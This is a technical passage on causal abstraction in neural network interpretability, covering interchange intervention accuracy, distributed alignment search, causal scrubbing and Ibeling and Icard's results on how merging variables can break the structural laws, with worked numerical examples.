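The last two weights have to be negative, but the printed matrix seems to have lost the minus signs and gives both as 0.99. With those weights, y would be 1.98 for the input (0, 1, 0, 1), and the network would wrongly answer no. The formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* does have the minus signs. Weights of zero would also work on 0/1 inputs, but the negative weights matter when inputs can be other numbers. For (0, 1, 0, 3), the distances are 1 and 3. With weights of zero, y would be 2, but with the negative weights it is 0, which correctly gives yes.

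Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the network with the algorithm by matching B₁ with the pair h₁ and h₂, B₂ with the pair h₃ and h₄, and C with y. They discard the second hidden layer. B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ is 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C is 1 when y is 0.

Now take the input (1, 1, 0, 1) and overwrite h₁ and h₂ with the values they have on (0, 1, 0, 1):

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | C |
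|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) after the patch | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes | 0, 0 | 1 |

The network changes its answer from no to yes. In the algorithm, copying B₁ from the second input changes it from 1 to 0. B₁ now equals B₂, so C changes from 0 to 1, which matches the change in the network's answer.

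This is an easy test, because the second pair is the same in both inputs and the patch recreates the whole first hidden layer of the other run. We get a harder test by taking h₁ and h₂ from (0, 1, 1, 1). The network answers no to both that input and (1, 1, 0, 1), but the algorithm predicts that the patched network will answer yes. It does, since the patched values are again 0, 1, 0, 1. We don't have to try the remaining combinations, because a and b are each 0 or 1 whichever inputs we take the values from, and the four cases in the first table cover every possibility.

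The match depends on where the patched values come from. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1 while the second pair is the same. The two units are equal, so B₁ should be 1 and the answer should be yes. But a is 2, y is 0.02, and the network's answer is no. This doesn't count against the abstraction, because no input makes both units positive. The functions π_V can be partial, leaving some activations without a translation. Beckers and Halpern required them to cover every combination of values, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues relaxed this requirement. An abstraction claim of this kind therefore doesn't cover activations that the network never produces on its own.

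### Interchange interventions and degrees of agreement

Activation patching always stays within this limit when it replaces a whole group, because it takes its values from real runs. An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input and replaces some of its variables with the values they take on one or more source inputs, each of which supplies its own separate set of variables. With two sources, we can take B₁ from one input and B₂ from another. The same definition applies to the algorithm, so it gives matching interventions on the network and the algorithm.

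It also provides a way to build the functions π_V. Each π_V maps the activations that an input produces in V's group to the value that the algorithm gives V on the same input. If two inputs produce identical activations in that group but different values of V, no such function exists, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that grouping.

Large trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. This is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output translates into the algorithm's output. With one source input, the formula is

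IIA = average over b and s of [τ(network's output on b, patched from s) = algorithm's output on τ(b), patched from τ(s)],

where the bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. If b and s are always the same input, IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy at reproducing the algorithm's answers.

Suppose a researcher studies the same small network but wrongly matches B₁ with h₁ alone. The 16 inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and the patched network agrees with the algorithm in 176 of them. IIA is therefore 69 per cent, even though the unpatched network solves the task perfectly. One failure occurs when the source is (0, 1, 0, 1) and the base is (1, 1, 0, 1). The difference within the source's first pair shows up in h₂, which the researcher didn't patch, so the network's answer stays no when the algorithm predicts yes. We should compare the 69 per cent with 50, not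 0, because with a patch that had no effect, the network would still agree with the algorithm in the half of cases where the base and source give B₁ the same value.

IIA is one version of approximate abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction using three choices: a measure of how similar two high-level states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the similarities into one number. IIA counts two states as similar if their outputs are the same, and takes the average. Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern had earlier used the largest discrepancy instead. That standard is harsh, since a network that fails on one patch in a thousand can do as badly as one that fails on a third of them. But an average can be high even when the algorithm is wrong on a whole class of inputs.

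IIA also compares only outputs, while exact transformation compares every high-level variable. In the months experiment, patching the starting month could give the right answer even if the activations we matched with the sum did not change as they should. To rule this out, researchers also have to check those activations.

### Features that share neurons

Constructive abstraction requires separate groups of low-level variables, and trained networks seldom cooperate. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network whose answer is true only if both of its 0/1 inputs are 1:

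- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- o = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The network's answer is true if o is positive. Its hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, since 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of that angle. The algorithm stores the first input in V₁ and the second in V₂, and its answer is true if both are true.

Suppose we match V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. On the input (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94. On (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. If we patch h₁ from the second run into the first, o is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network's answer is false. The algorithm predicts true, because V₁ is now true and V₂ was already true. So the algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the network under this matching.

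We can undo the rotation by defining y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. On the input (0, 1), we replace y₁ = 0 with y₁ = 1 from the other run, leave y₂ at 1, and convert back to h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Then o is 0.08, and the answer is true. The network is the same in both tests. Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the first, negative result was spurious because it came from an arbitrary decision to describe the hidden layer neuron by neuron.

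A bijective translation is a re-description of this kind in which each state in the old variables corresponds to exactly one state in the new ones, and vice versa, so no information is lost. To compute a new variable, we convert the current state to the old variables, apply the network's own functions, and convert the result to the new variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that the new description is always an exact transformation of the old one. After the rotation, for example, the same network has the hidden variables y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, and its answer is true if 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ is greater than 1.8.

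Intervening on one of the new variables gives each neuron a value that depends on what the neuron would have computed, whereas an ordinary intervention would replace the neuron's function with a constant. For example, setting y₁ to 1 adds 0.94 to h₁ and 0.34 to h₂ if y₁ was 0, and adds nothing if y₁ was already 1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the term "interventional" for this kind of operation, which takes the old functions and returns new ones.

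Interventionals are so general that many of them don't resemble setting a variable at all. One example takes a variable that can be 0 or 1 and reverses whatever its function returns. If we apply it twice, we are back where we started, whereas setting a variable to the same value twice is no different from setting it once. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore look for sets of operations that form an intervention algebra, which means that they combine in the same way as ordinary interventions. This comes down to two rules:

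- If two operations set different variables, their order does not matter.
- If two operations set the same variable, the last one wins.

Setting the digits of a whole number follows both rules. If we change the tens digit of 347 to 9 and the units digit to 2, we get 392 in either order. If we then change the tens digit to 5, the earlier 9 has no effect on the result. We can treat the digits as separate variables even if a program stores the number as a single variable.

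Other operations look just as reasonable but break the first rule. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 3). One operation sets the first neuron to 0, and the other sets the sum of both to 6 by adding the same amount to each. If we set the neuron first, we get (0, 3) and then (1.5, 4.5). If we set the sum first, we get (2, 4) and then (0, 4). Because the order changes the result, these two operations can't be interventions on two separate variables.

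Interventions that come from a bijective translation always obey both rules, so the rules do not help us choose between translations. Geiger, Harding and Icard show how strange a translation can be with a circuit for the pairs task in which D₁ records whether the first pair matches and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of this circuit is devoted to the second pair. But if we define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂, we recover the variables of the original algorithm. Setting B₁ to 1 then means fixing D₁ at 1 and rewriting D₂'s function so that it checks only whether the second pair matches. It is debatable whether this circuit really compares the pairs one at a time.

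They nevertheless define implementation in these terms. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system from a suitable class. The class could contain only rotations, all linear maps, or every possible re-description, though in the last case the definition excludes almost nothing.

### Distributed alignment search

In the 20-degree example, we knew which rotation to undo. Distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used on Llama, finds a rotation when nobody knows it in advance. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes it as a "what-then-where" method, because the researcher proposes an algorithm first and then looks for it in the network. The procedure has five steps:

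1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's intermediate variables.
2. Pick a base input and one or more source inputs at random. Carry out the interchange intervention on the algorithm and record its output as the target.
3. Run the network on the same inputs. Rotate the layer's activations with a matrix R, replace the dimensions assigned to each variable with those from its source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
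4. Measure how far the network's output is from the target, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error. The network's weights stay the same.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then calculate IIA with the final R.

The third step is the patching formula from the months experiment in different notation. Some dimensions usually remain unassigned and keep their values from the base run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a subspace for activity irrelevant to the algorithm. Researchers originally chose the number of dimensions by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version of the method that learns it during training.

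Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small network that they had trained to solve the pairs task, with random lists of numbers as the objects. The table shows the best IIA they obtained in each layer, with 16 neurons per layer and a setting of 8 for the size of the patch:

| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
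| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three algorithms solve the task, so the network's answers alone could not distinguish them. The search found a perfect match for the algorithm that compares both pairs, but only in the first layer. The later layers probably begin to combine the two comparisons. For the same algorithm and layer, a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60, and the whole-neuron matching closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73.

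The 0.90 in the second row probably reflects the search, which may have missed the best rotation, rather than the network. If an algorithm with two intermediate variables matches the network perfectly, it should still match perfectly after we drop one of them. A low IIA is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is absent. The high scores also need some caution, because they are the best of three attempts and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the data they used to train the rotation.

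As a check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, whose answers were no better than guessing. The search could not raise IIA above chance in small random networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They think this confirms that the method can't create new behaviour out of random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but the results for the larger ones suggest that a search with enough dimensions can find a partial match in a network that has learned nothing.

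Their second experiment shows that even a perfect IIA score leaves some questions open. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each example differ by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first of the two differing words implies the second. IIA was 1.00 in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers.

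They then trained a second rotation within the dimensions they had matched with the word relation, to see whether those dimensions could be split further. One part encoded the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Patching both words also changes their relation, so the original test could not distinguish these two possibilities. In the network for the pairs task, the same procedure scored 0.51, no better than chance, so that network does seem to store whether the objects match without storing which objects they are.

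### One input at a time

Every comparison of the two models since the definition of exact transformation has used one input and one intervention at a time. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave out probability because the networks they study are deterministic. Probability returns only when researchers calculate an average such as IIA.

The original definition by Rubenstein and colleagues is weaker in this respect, because it compares only the distributions that result from each intervention. Suppose the input is a fair coin toss that neither model includes as a variable. A network that copies the toss and an algorithm that reverses it both output 1 on half the tosses, so their distributions agree even though their outputs differ on every toss.

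Ibeling and Icard define a probabilistic version that compares more than one intervention at once. It uses the counterfactual distribution, the joint probability of all the potential outcomes, and requires

P_H = τ_*(P_L),

where P_L and P_H are the counterfactual distributions of the two models. The symbol τ_* means that we translate each possible row of potential outcomes in L into a row for H, and then add up the probabilities of all the rows that have the same translation. The definition doesn't mention equations, so it applies equally to structural models and to tables of potential outcomes. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) goes further in this direction and states a similar commuting condition for models that have probabilities as their basic ingredients and no structural equations.

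If a network and an algorithm satisfy the deterministic equation on every input, they also satisfy the probabilistic version for any input distribution. Each input's row of potential outcomes translates into the algorithm's row for the same input, and both rows are weighted by that input's probability. This argument does not assume that the potential outcomes of different variables are independent. The converse is false, because two distributions can be equal even if the individual units do not correspond, as with the coin toss.

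In Ibeling and Icard's aspirin example, a detailed model distinguishes between doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 milligrams, and a coarse model records only whether a person took aspirin. The coarse model is a constructive abstraction if, for each person, every dose has the same outcome. If 300 milligrams would leave someone's headache unchanged and 600 would cure it, "took aspirin" has no single outcome for that person. But the detailed table may contain only one of those two potential outcomes. The conflict then doesn't show up in the translation, though the coarse table may violate composition.

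## How abstraction can break the structural laws

Suppose the person in the aspirin example took the smaller dose, which failed, when the larger one would have worked. The coarse model then describes someone who took aspirin and still has a headache, but would not have one if somebody made them take aspirin. This description violates composition, even though nothing about the person is unusual. Ibeling and Icard suggest that leaving out details that make a causal difference is a plausible source of such failures in general.

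### Merging two values

Their smallest example has one unit and two variables: X, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and Y, which can be 0 or 1. To match the aspirin case, we can read the values of X as no aspirin, 300 milligrams and 600 milligrams, and let Y be 1 if the headache persists. The coarse model merges the two doses, so X′ is 1 for anyone who takes aspirin. Y′ is the same as Y.

| Model | No intervention | Somebody imposes aspirin | Somebody removes the headache |
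|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | X = 1, Y = 1 | Y(X=2) = 0 | X(Y=0) = 1 |
| Coarse | X′ = 1, Y′ = 1 | Y′(X′=1) = 0 | X′(Y′=0) = 1 |

In the last column, the headache goes away by some other means, which doesn't alter the dose the person took earlier.

Two equations represent the detailed model: X = 1, and Y = 0 if X = 2 but 1 otherwise. They always have exactly one solution, and they reproduce every entry in the first row. The second row is an exact translation of the first, so the coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one. But the coarse model breaks both composition and reversibility. Without intervention, X′ and Y′ are both 1, so by composition, setting X′ to 1 should leave Y′ at 1, but in the table Y′ is 0. Setting X′ to 1 makes Y′ equal 0, and setting Y′ to 0 makes X′ equal 1, so by reversibility, Y′ should be 0 without intervention, but it is 1.

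Ibeling and Icard prove that any constructive abstraction preserves effectiveness, meaning that if interventions always succeed in the detailed model, they also always succeed in the abstract one. Merging can break only composition and reversibility, which compare outcomes under different interventions.

The detailed table has no entry for Y(X=1), the result of imposing the dose that the person took anyway. By composition, it has to be 1. Ibeling and Icard add this entry in their second example. Setting X to 1 and setting X to 2 both translate into setting X′ to 1, but the headache persists in the first case and not in the second. Y′(X′=1) would have to be both 1 and 0, so no abstraction under this translation can include it. The problem is now that the question "what would happen if this person took aspirin?" has no single answer, rather than that the coarse model breaks a law.

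If a detailed model obeys composition and each coarse entry is well defined, meaning that all the detailed interventions behind it agree, then the coarse model can violate composition only if the detailed model leaves out some outcomes. Suppose the detailed model lists every outcome, and we set a coarse variable to the value it already has. One of the detailed interventions behind this sets each detailed variable in the coarse variable's group to the value it already has, and by composition that changes nothing. The other interventions agree with this one, so the coarse entry doesn't change either, and the coarse model obeys composition. Reversibility then follows if the coarse model has no feedback.

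### Every table abstracts a lawful model

Ibeling and Icard's main theorem about abstraction is that any potential-outcomes model, including one that breaks the laws, is a constructive abstraction of some representable model. Merging can therefore account for every failure of the laws. To prove the theorem, they build the detailed model by giving each intervention its own copy of every variable. A copy can take any of the original variable's values, or it can be blank.

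The coarse aspirin table covers three situations, so the construction needs three copies of X and three of Y:

| Situation | X₁ | Y₁ | X₂ | Y₂ | X₃ | Y₃ | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X₁ to 1 | 1 | 0 | blank | blank | blank | blank | X′ = 1, Y′ = 0 |
| Set Y₂ to 0 | blank | blank | 1 | 0 | blank | blank | X′ = 1, Y′ = 0 |
| No intervention | blank | blank | blank | blank | 1 | 1 | X′ = 1, Y′ = 1 |

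To translate a row, we read off whichever copy of each variable is not blank. The equations are look-up rules. Y₁ is 0 if X₁ is 1, and blank otherwise. X₂ is 1 if Y₂ is 0 and the first pair of copies is blank. X₃ and Y₃ take the person's actual values if all the earlier copies are blank. Each copy depends only on earlier ones, so the equations always have exactly one solution, and the laws hold.

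The structural laws hold because X₁ was blank, so setting it to 1 doesn't impose a value that it already had. X₃ represents aspirin that the person chose to take, while X₁ represents aspirin that an experimenter imposes, and the two can have different effects.

This explanation is realistic for some failures. When people resent a compulsory training programme, for instance, "enrolled" merges two conditions that differ in this way. For other failures, the copies may be only a formal device. The theorem guarantees that some lawful detailed model exists, but the model's details need not correspond to anything real, so we can't use the theorem to show that a particular violation has a hidden cause.

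The construction also works only because the detailed table in the proof omits an outcome. Setting X₃ to 1 is another way of setting X′ to 1, and it leaves Y₃ at 1. If we include this outcome, Y′(X′=1) again has to be both 0 and 1.

### Hidden versions of a treatment

In the potential outcomes framework, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) includes the condition that makes merging safe. Its first part is that a unit's outcomes do not depend on which treatments other units receive. Its second part is that no treatment has hidden versions that lead to different outcomes for the same unit. Ibeling and Icard point out that this second part restates the condition for merging doses of aspirin.

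The condition applies to each person separately, so it isn't enough for the doses to have the same average effect. Suppose 300 milligrams cures one half of a population and 600 milligrams cures only the other half. Both doses cure 50 per cent of people, but "took aspirin" has no definite outcome for anyone, because each person's recovery depends on the dose.

The first half of SUTVA also lets us treat different treatment assignments as the same. If one patient's survival could depend on everyone's treatment, a complete description of the treatment would list what every patient received. When we describe it only by what that patient received, we merge all the lists that give that patient the same treatment, which is safe only if the other patients' treatments don't affect that patient's survival. A trained network easily satisfies this half of SUTVA, because its weights are fixed and running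 it on one input doesn't affect how it processes another.

Ibeling and Icard also discuss ways to repair a failed merge. One is to coarsen the outcome. Two doses may leave a patient in different states of health, but if the patient survives on both, the doses are interchangeable in a model whose only outcome is survival. Another is to treat the dose as random, so that "took aspirin" means an even chance of either dose and cures the headache with some probability. Ibeling and Icard regard this as a different definition of abstraction, because it mixes incompatible outcomes that would rule out the coarse model under the original definition.

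If we write coarse equations without checking whether one coarse value covers detailed values with different effects, the resulting model may not describe the original. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example with the equations X = 0 and Y = X + 2, where X can be 0 or 1 and Y can be 2 or 3. The coarse model replaces X with a variable Z that is True for both values, and renames Y as W. The paper's general recipe for coarse equations allows a value of W if at least one detailed state that translates to the coarse state satisfies the equation for Y. This allows W = 2 because X could be 0, and W = 3 because X could be 1. The equation for W becomes W = W, which both values satisfy, so the coarse model has two solutions where the detailed model has one.

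They call the result a constructive translation that is not a constructive abstraction, and leave a full account of when the recipe works to future research. Bijective translations, such as rotations of a layer's activations, can't fail in this way because they never merge different activations. The failure can occur afterwards, when a researcher treats many different activations as "the first pair differs".

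### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

A trained network is a structural model and satisfies all the structural laws, but a coarse description of it may not. This is an inference from Ibeling and Icard's results, which concern causal models in general.

The small network discussed earlier judges whether two pairs of inputs either both match or both differ. Its first two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, are (1, 0) when the first pair is 1, 0, and (0, 1) when the pair is 0, 1. In both cases the algorithm's variable B₁ is 0, meaning that the first pair differs. The two hidden states are thus two versions of one high-level value, much like two doses of aspirin. If later layers respond to them differently, "set B₁ to 0" has no definite effect.

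With a network, we can run both versions on the same input, whereas someone who studies aspirin can't give the same person both doses for the same headache. A complete set of experiments on the network would therefore give us an ill-defined high-level effect, as in the second example. We would get a well-defined effect that breaks a law, as in the first example, only if we tested some versions and not others.

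Composition also gives us a test. We choose a base input and a source input on which the algorithm's variable has the same value, then replace that variable's activations in the base run with those from the source run. The matching intervention in the algorithm sets the variable to the value it already has, so nothing else changes. If the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, the network's answer must also stay the same. For Llama, we could take the activations for the starting month from a question about six months after October and insert them into a question about two months after October. The answer should still be December.

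We run the test on the small network with the base (1, 0, 1, 0) and the source (0, 1, 1, 0). The two values in the first pair differ from each other in both the base and the source. We compare the network with a variant whose second layer ignores h₂. In the table, a is the first pair's contribution, which is h₁ + h₂ in the original and h₁ in the variant, and b is the second pair's contribution. As before, y = 0 means yes.

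| Run | h₁, h₂ | a | b | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, base | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Original, after the swap | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Variant, base | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Variant, after the swap | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |

The original network passes and the variant fails. B₁ has the same value on both inputs in 128 of the 256 combinations of base and source. None of these swaps changes the original network's answer, but 32 change the variant's.

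Suppose a researcher tried only this one swap on the variant. The first pair differs and the answer is yes. Setting the first pair to "differs" changes the answer to no. If the researcher instead sets the answer to no, the first pair still differs, because the output can't influence earlier layers. These results match the coarse aspirin table, with "the first pair differs" in place of "took aspirin", and they violate both composition and reversibility. A second swap, using the activations (1, 0) from another input, would leave the answer at yes and show the researcher that the effect of setting B₁ to 0 depends on which version of the activations is swapped in.

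The variant's problem is easy to detect because it also gives wrong answers without any intervention. It treats the pair 0, 1 as a match and gets 4 of the 16 inputs wrong. But a network can answer all 16 inputs correctly and still fail the test, in which case testing on ordinary inputs would not reveal the problem. Suppose the second layer uses h₁ when x₁ is 1 and h₂ when x₁ is 0, and that x₁ reaches it through a separate connection. The unit it uses is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when the pair matches, so every answer is correct. After the same swap, x₁ is still 1 and the network still uses h₁, but h₁ is now 0, so the answer changes to no. Again, 32 of the 128 swaps change the answer.

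Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a group of neurons with no influence on the output would always pass. In the earlier example where a researcher wrongly matches B₁ with h₁ alone in the original network, 112 of the 128 same-value swaps leave the answer unchanged, as they should. When the base and source have different values of B₁, the network agrees with the algorithm in only 64 of 128 cases, which is no better than chance. Most of the evidence against the match therefore comes from swaps that are supposed to change the value of B₁.

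The test can also miss hidden versions. Suppose that in some network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect when the two values in the base's own first pair differ, but different effects when they match. Every same-value swap would succeed, although setting B₁ to 0 would still be ambiguous for half the inputs. To find this, we would need to patch (1, 0) and then (0, 1) into a base whose first pair matches, and compare the two answers.

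A network can also pass the test while keeping the differences between versions. In the earlier experiment on negation, BERT seems to have stored two words where the algorithm had a single variable for their relation, and IIA was still 1.00. A safe merge requires only that different pairs of words with the same relation be interchangeable in their effect on the model's answer, and these were.

### Causal scrubbing

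*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations we can replace with activations from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The method makes those replacements at random and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood Research used it to study how a small language model continues patterns from earlier in a text, and how another network classifies sequences of parentheses.

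The procedure works backwards from the output. For the network that compares pairs, we can treat h₁ and h₂ as one node and h₃ and h₄ as another:

1. Start with a base input, such as (1, 0, 1, 0), for which the answer is yes.
2. Pick a random input for which the algorithm gives the same answer, such as (0, 0, 1, 1). Both of its pairs match.
3. Pick another input whose first pair matches, such as (1, 1, 0, 1), and take h₁ and h₂ from it.
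4. Separately pick an input whose second pair matches, such as (0, 1, 0, 0), and take h₃ and h₄ from it.
5. Compute the rest of the network from these activations and compare the answer with the original one.

All four hidden units are 0 here, so the answer is still yes. The replacement in step 2 preserves the algorithm's output, and the replacements in steps 3 and 4 preserve its intermediate variables. The variant that ignores h₂ would fail whenever step 2 produced an input with two differing pairs and step 3 then picked an input that begins with 0, 1.

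The choice of nodes matters because sampling h₁ and h₂ separately could make the original network fail for a reason unrelated to the algorithm. We could take h₁ from a run that begins 0, 1 and h₂ from a run that begins 1, 0. Both units would then be 0, and the rest of the network would compute its output as if the first pair matched, even though that pair differs in both runs.

Causal scrubbing is in some ways more demanding than a single same-value swap, because it replaces many activations at once and uses values from arbitrary inputs for connections that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. In other ways it is less demanding than an ordinary interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues note that the algorithm is used only to select inputs and that nobody intervenes on it. The method therefore doesn't establish which interventions on the network correspond to which interventions on the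 algorithm. It also never tests a prediction that the answer will change, because every replacement is supposed to preserve the answer.

This means a hypothesis can pass even if it claims too much. Suppose the hypothesis is that each pair of hidden units stores all four input numbers. Two inputs then have the same high-level value only if they are identical, so steps 3 and 4 have to reuse the input from step 2. The network runs on that input and gives the right answer, so the hypothesis passes. But h₁ and h₂ are both 0 on eight different inputs, so no function could recover the four numbers from them. The definition of constructive abstraction requires such a function and therefore rules the hypothesis out.

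### What experiments test and what they take for granted

A network satisfies the structural laws because of how it computes, and the algorithm satisfies them because researchers write it as a structural model, so researchers don't need to assume the laws separately. But the algorithm's variables may merge activations that have different effects.

Interchange interventions partly test this even when researchers don't intend them to. The algorithm makes the same prediction for every source with the same high-level value, so if two versions of that value have different effects, at least one must differ from the prediction. Same-value swaps, in which the source and base share a high-level value, also test composition directly, but their number depends on how researchers choose the inputs. With random pairs, half of the swaps are of this kind if the variable is equally often 0 and 1, but only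 one in twelve is if the variable is a starting month and all twelve months are equally common. In the month example, a model could fail every same-value swap and still have an IIA of almost 92 per cent. If researchers choose only pairs for which the answer should change, they include no same-value swaps.

An average also hides the pattern of failures. An IIA of 75 per cent could mean that every version of a value fails a quarter of the time, or that three versions always work and a fourth never does. In the second case, the high-level variable may be sound if we exclude the fourth version. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of source would distinguish the two cases. Averaging across sources resembles the repair that treats the dose of aspirin as random, and it gives up the claim that the intervention has a definite effect on each input.

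If every source in the months experiment phrases its question the same way, the results don't show whether "October" has the same effect when it comes from a date, a different sentence or another language. Researchers who claim to have found the variable for the starting month, without restricting the claim to their own prompts, assume that those other sources contain no hidden versions. They have tested composition only for the activations they swapped, and are assuming that it holds for the rest.

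## What a causal graph asserts

A causal graph represents claims that go beyond the structural laws. In Ibeling and Icard's graph of a structural model, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from X to Y if the function for Y takes X as an input. A two-headed arc connects two variables if they share an outside factor or their outside factors are correlated.

Take the lottery for training places, where Z is the offer, A is enrolment and Y is later employment. It has three equations:

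- Z = U_Z
- A = f_A(Z, U_A)
- Y = f_Y(A, U_Y)

The draw is random, so U_Z is independent of the other two factors. But motivated people may be more likely both to enrol and to find work, so U_A and U_Y are correlated. The graph is therefore Z → A → Y, with an arc A ↔ Y.

An arrow only means that an effect is possible, since f_A could return 1 for everybody, whatever the offer. The missing arrows and arcs express the graph's assumptions. Here there is no arrow from the offer to employment, no arrow that runs backwards, and no arc between the offer and anything else.

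### Exclusion restrictions and independences

Ibeling and Icard translate these missing arrows and arcs into two schemas, patterns that each give one assumption for every choice of variables and values.

The exclusion restriction schema covers missing arrows. Let p be an intervention that sets all of Y's direct causes, and let a be an intervention that sets those causes to the same values and sets some other variables too. Then for every unit,

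Y(a) = Y(p).

In the lottery, this gives:

- Y(Z=z, A=a) = Y(A=a)
- A(Z=z, Y=y) = A(Z=z)
- Z(A=a, Y=y) = Z

The first line is the stronger form of the restriction, which includes outcome decomposition.

The counterfactual independence schema covers missing arcs. Take two groups of variables that have no member in common and no arc between them. For each variable, consider its potential outcomes when we set its direct causes. The outcomes in one group must be independent of the outcomes in the other:

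P(y₁(p₁), y₂(p₂), … and y′₁(p′₁), y′₂(p′₂), …) = P(y₁(p₁), y₂(p₂), …) × P(y′₁(p′₁), y′₂(p′₂), …),

where y₁(p₁) is short for "Y₁ takes the value y₁ when we set its direct causes to p₁". In the lottery, Z forms one group, and A and Y form the other. One instance is

P(Z=1, A(Z=0)=0, A(Z=1)=1) = P(Z=1) × P(A(Z=0)=0, A(Z=1)=1),

which means that compliers win the lottery as often as anyone else. The schema gives no such equation for enrolment and employment, because an arc joins them.

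We can check an exclusion restriction one unit at a time, since it compares entries in the same row of the table. Independence depends on how common the rows are. Here are two populations with the same four types of people:

| Type | Z | A if Z is set to 0 | A if Z is set to 1 | Share in population 1 | Share in population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier with an offer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 40% |
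| Complier without an offer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| Never enrols, with an offer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| Never enrols, without an offer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 40% |

In the first population, half of each group has an offer. In the second, 80 per cent of compliers and 20 per cent of the others have one, so the offer is not independent of how people respond to it. Any condition we state for each row separately holds in both populations or in neither, so no such condition can express independence.

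Monotonicity, which rules out people who would enrol only without an offer, is the reverse case. We can state it for a single unit, but no graph with an arrow from Z to A implies it, because the arrow lets enrolment depend on the offer in any way. Ibeling and Icard conclude that neither kind of assumption includes the other.

Each input to a network is a unit, so a single input can refute an exclusion restriction. In the months algorithm, the restriction is that once we have set the sum, also changing the starting month does not change the answer. An independence claim about the same variables is undefined until we choose a distribution of inputs.

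The independence schema also requires independence between whole groups of outside factors, not just between pairs. Suppose two outside factors are fair coin tosses and a third is 1 exactly when the tosses differ. Any two of the three are independent, so if arcs were drawn only between dependent pairs, there would be none, even though the first two factors together determine the third. Zhao (2025), in *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs*, discusses a pairwise definition and notes that independence between groups is a stronger condition. Ibeling and Icard's definition of an arc also mentions only pairs, so their results require reading it as a condition on groups.

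### Everything that follows from a graph

Ibeling and Icard's third theorem establishes that, for any graph without cycles, everything we can derive from the two schemas, the structural laws and the rules of probability is true in every structural model with that graph. For some graphs, the converse also holds, so we can derive every statement about counterfactual probabilities that is true in all those models. The converse requires the arcs to form a disjoint union of complete graphs, which means that the variables fall into separate groups, with an arc between every two members of a group and no arcs between groups. The lottery's graph meets this condition, with Z in one group and A and Y in the other. A graph with arcs X ↔ Y ↔ Z but no arc X ↔ Z does not meet it.

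The proof first uses the laws and the exclusion restrictions to reduce each row of the table to a short list of each variable's outcomes under settings of its direct causes. Independence then makes the probability of a row a product with one term per group. If a statement doesn't contradict the axioms, some choice of numbers for these terms makes it true. Giving each group one outside factor with the right probabilities, and having each function return its value from the list, produces a structural model with those numbers.

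Some of the consequences are hard to see in the graph. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets coaching (X) for a test. People pass the test (W) if and only if they are coached and diligent. A pass raises the chance of an interview (Z) from 25 to 75 per cent, and people get the job (Y) if they have an interview and are diligent. Half of the people are diligent, but nobody records who is. The graph is X → W → Z → Y, with an arc W ↔ Y for diligence.

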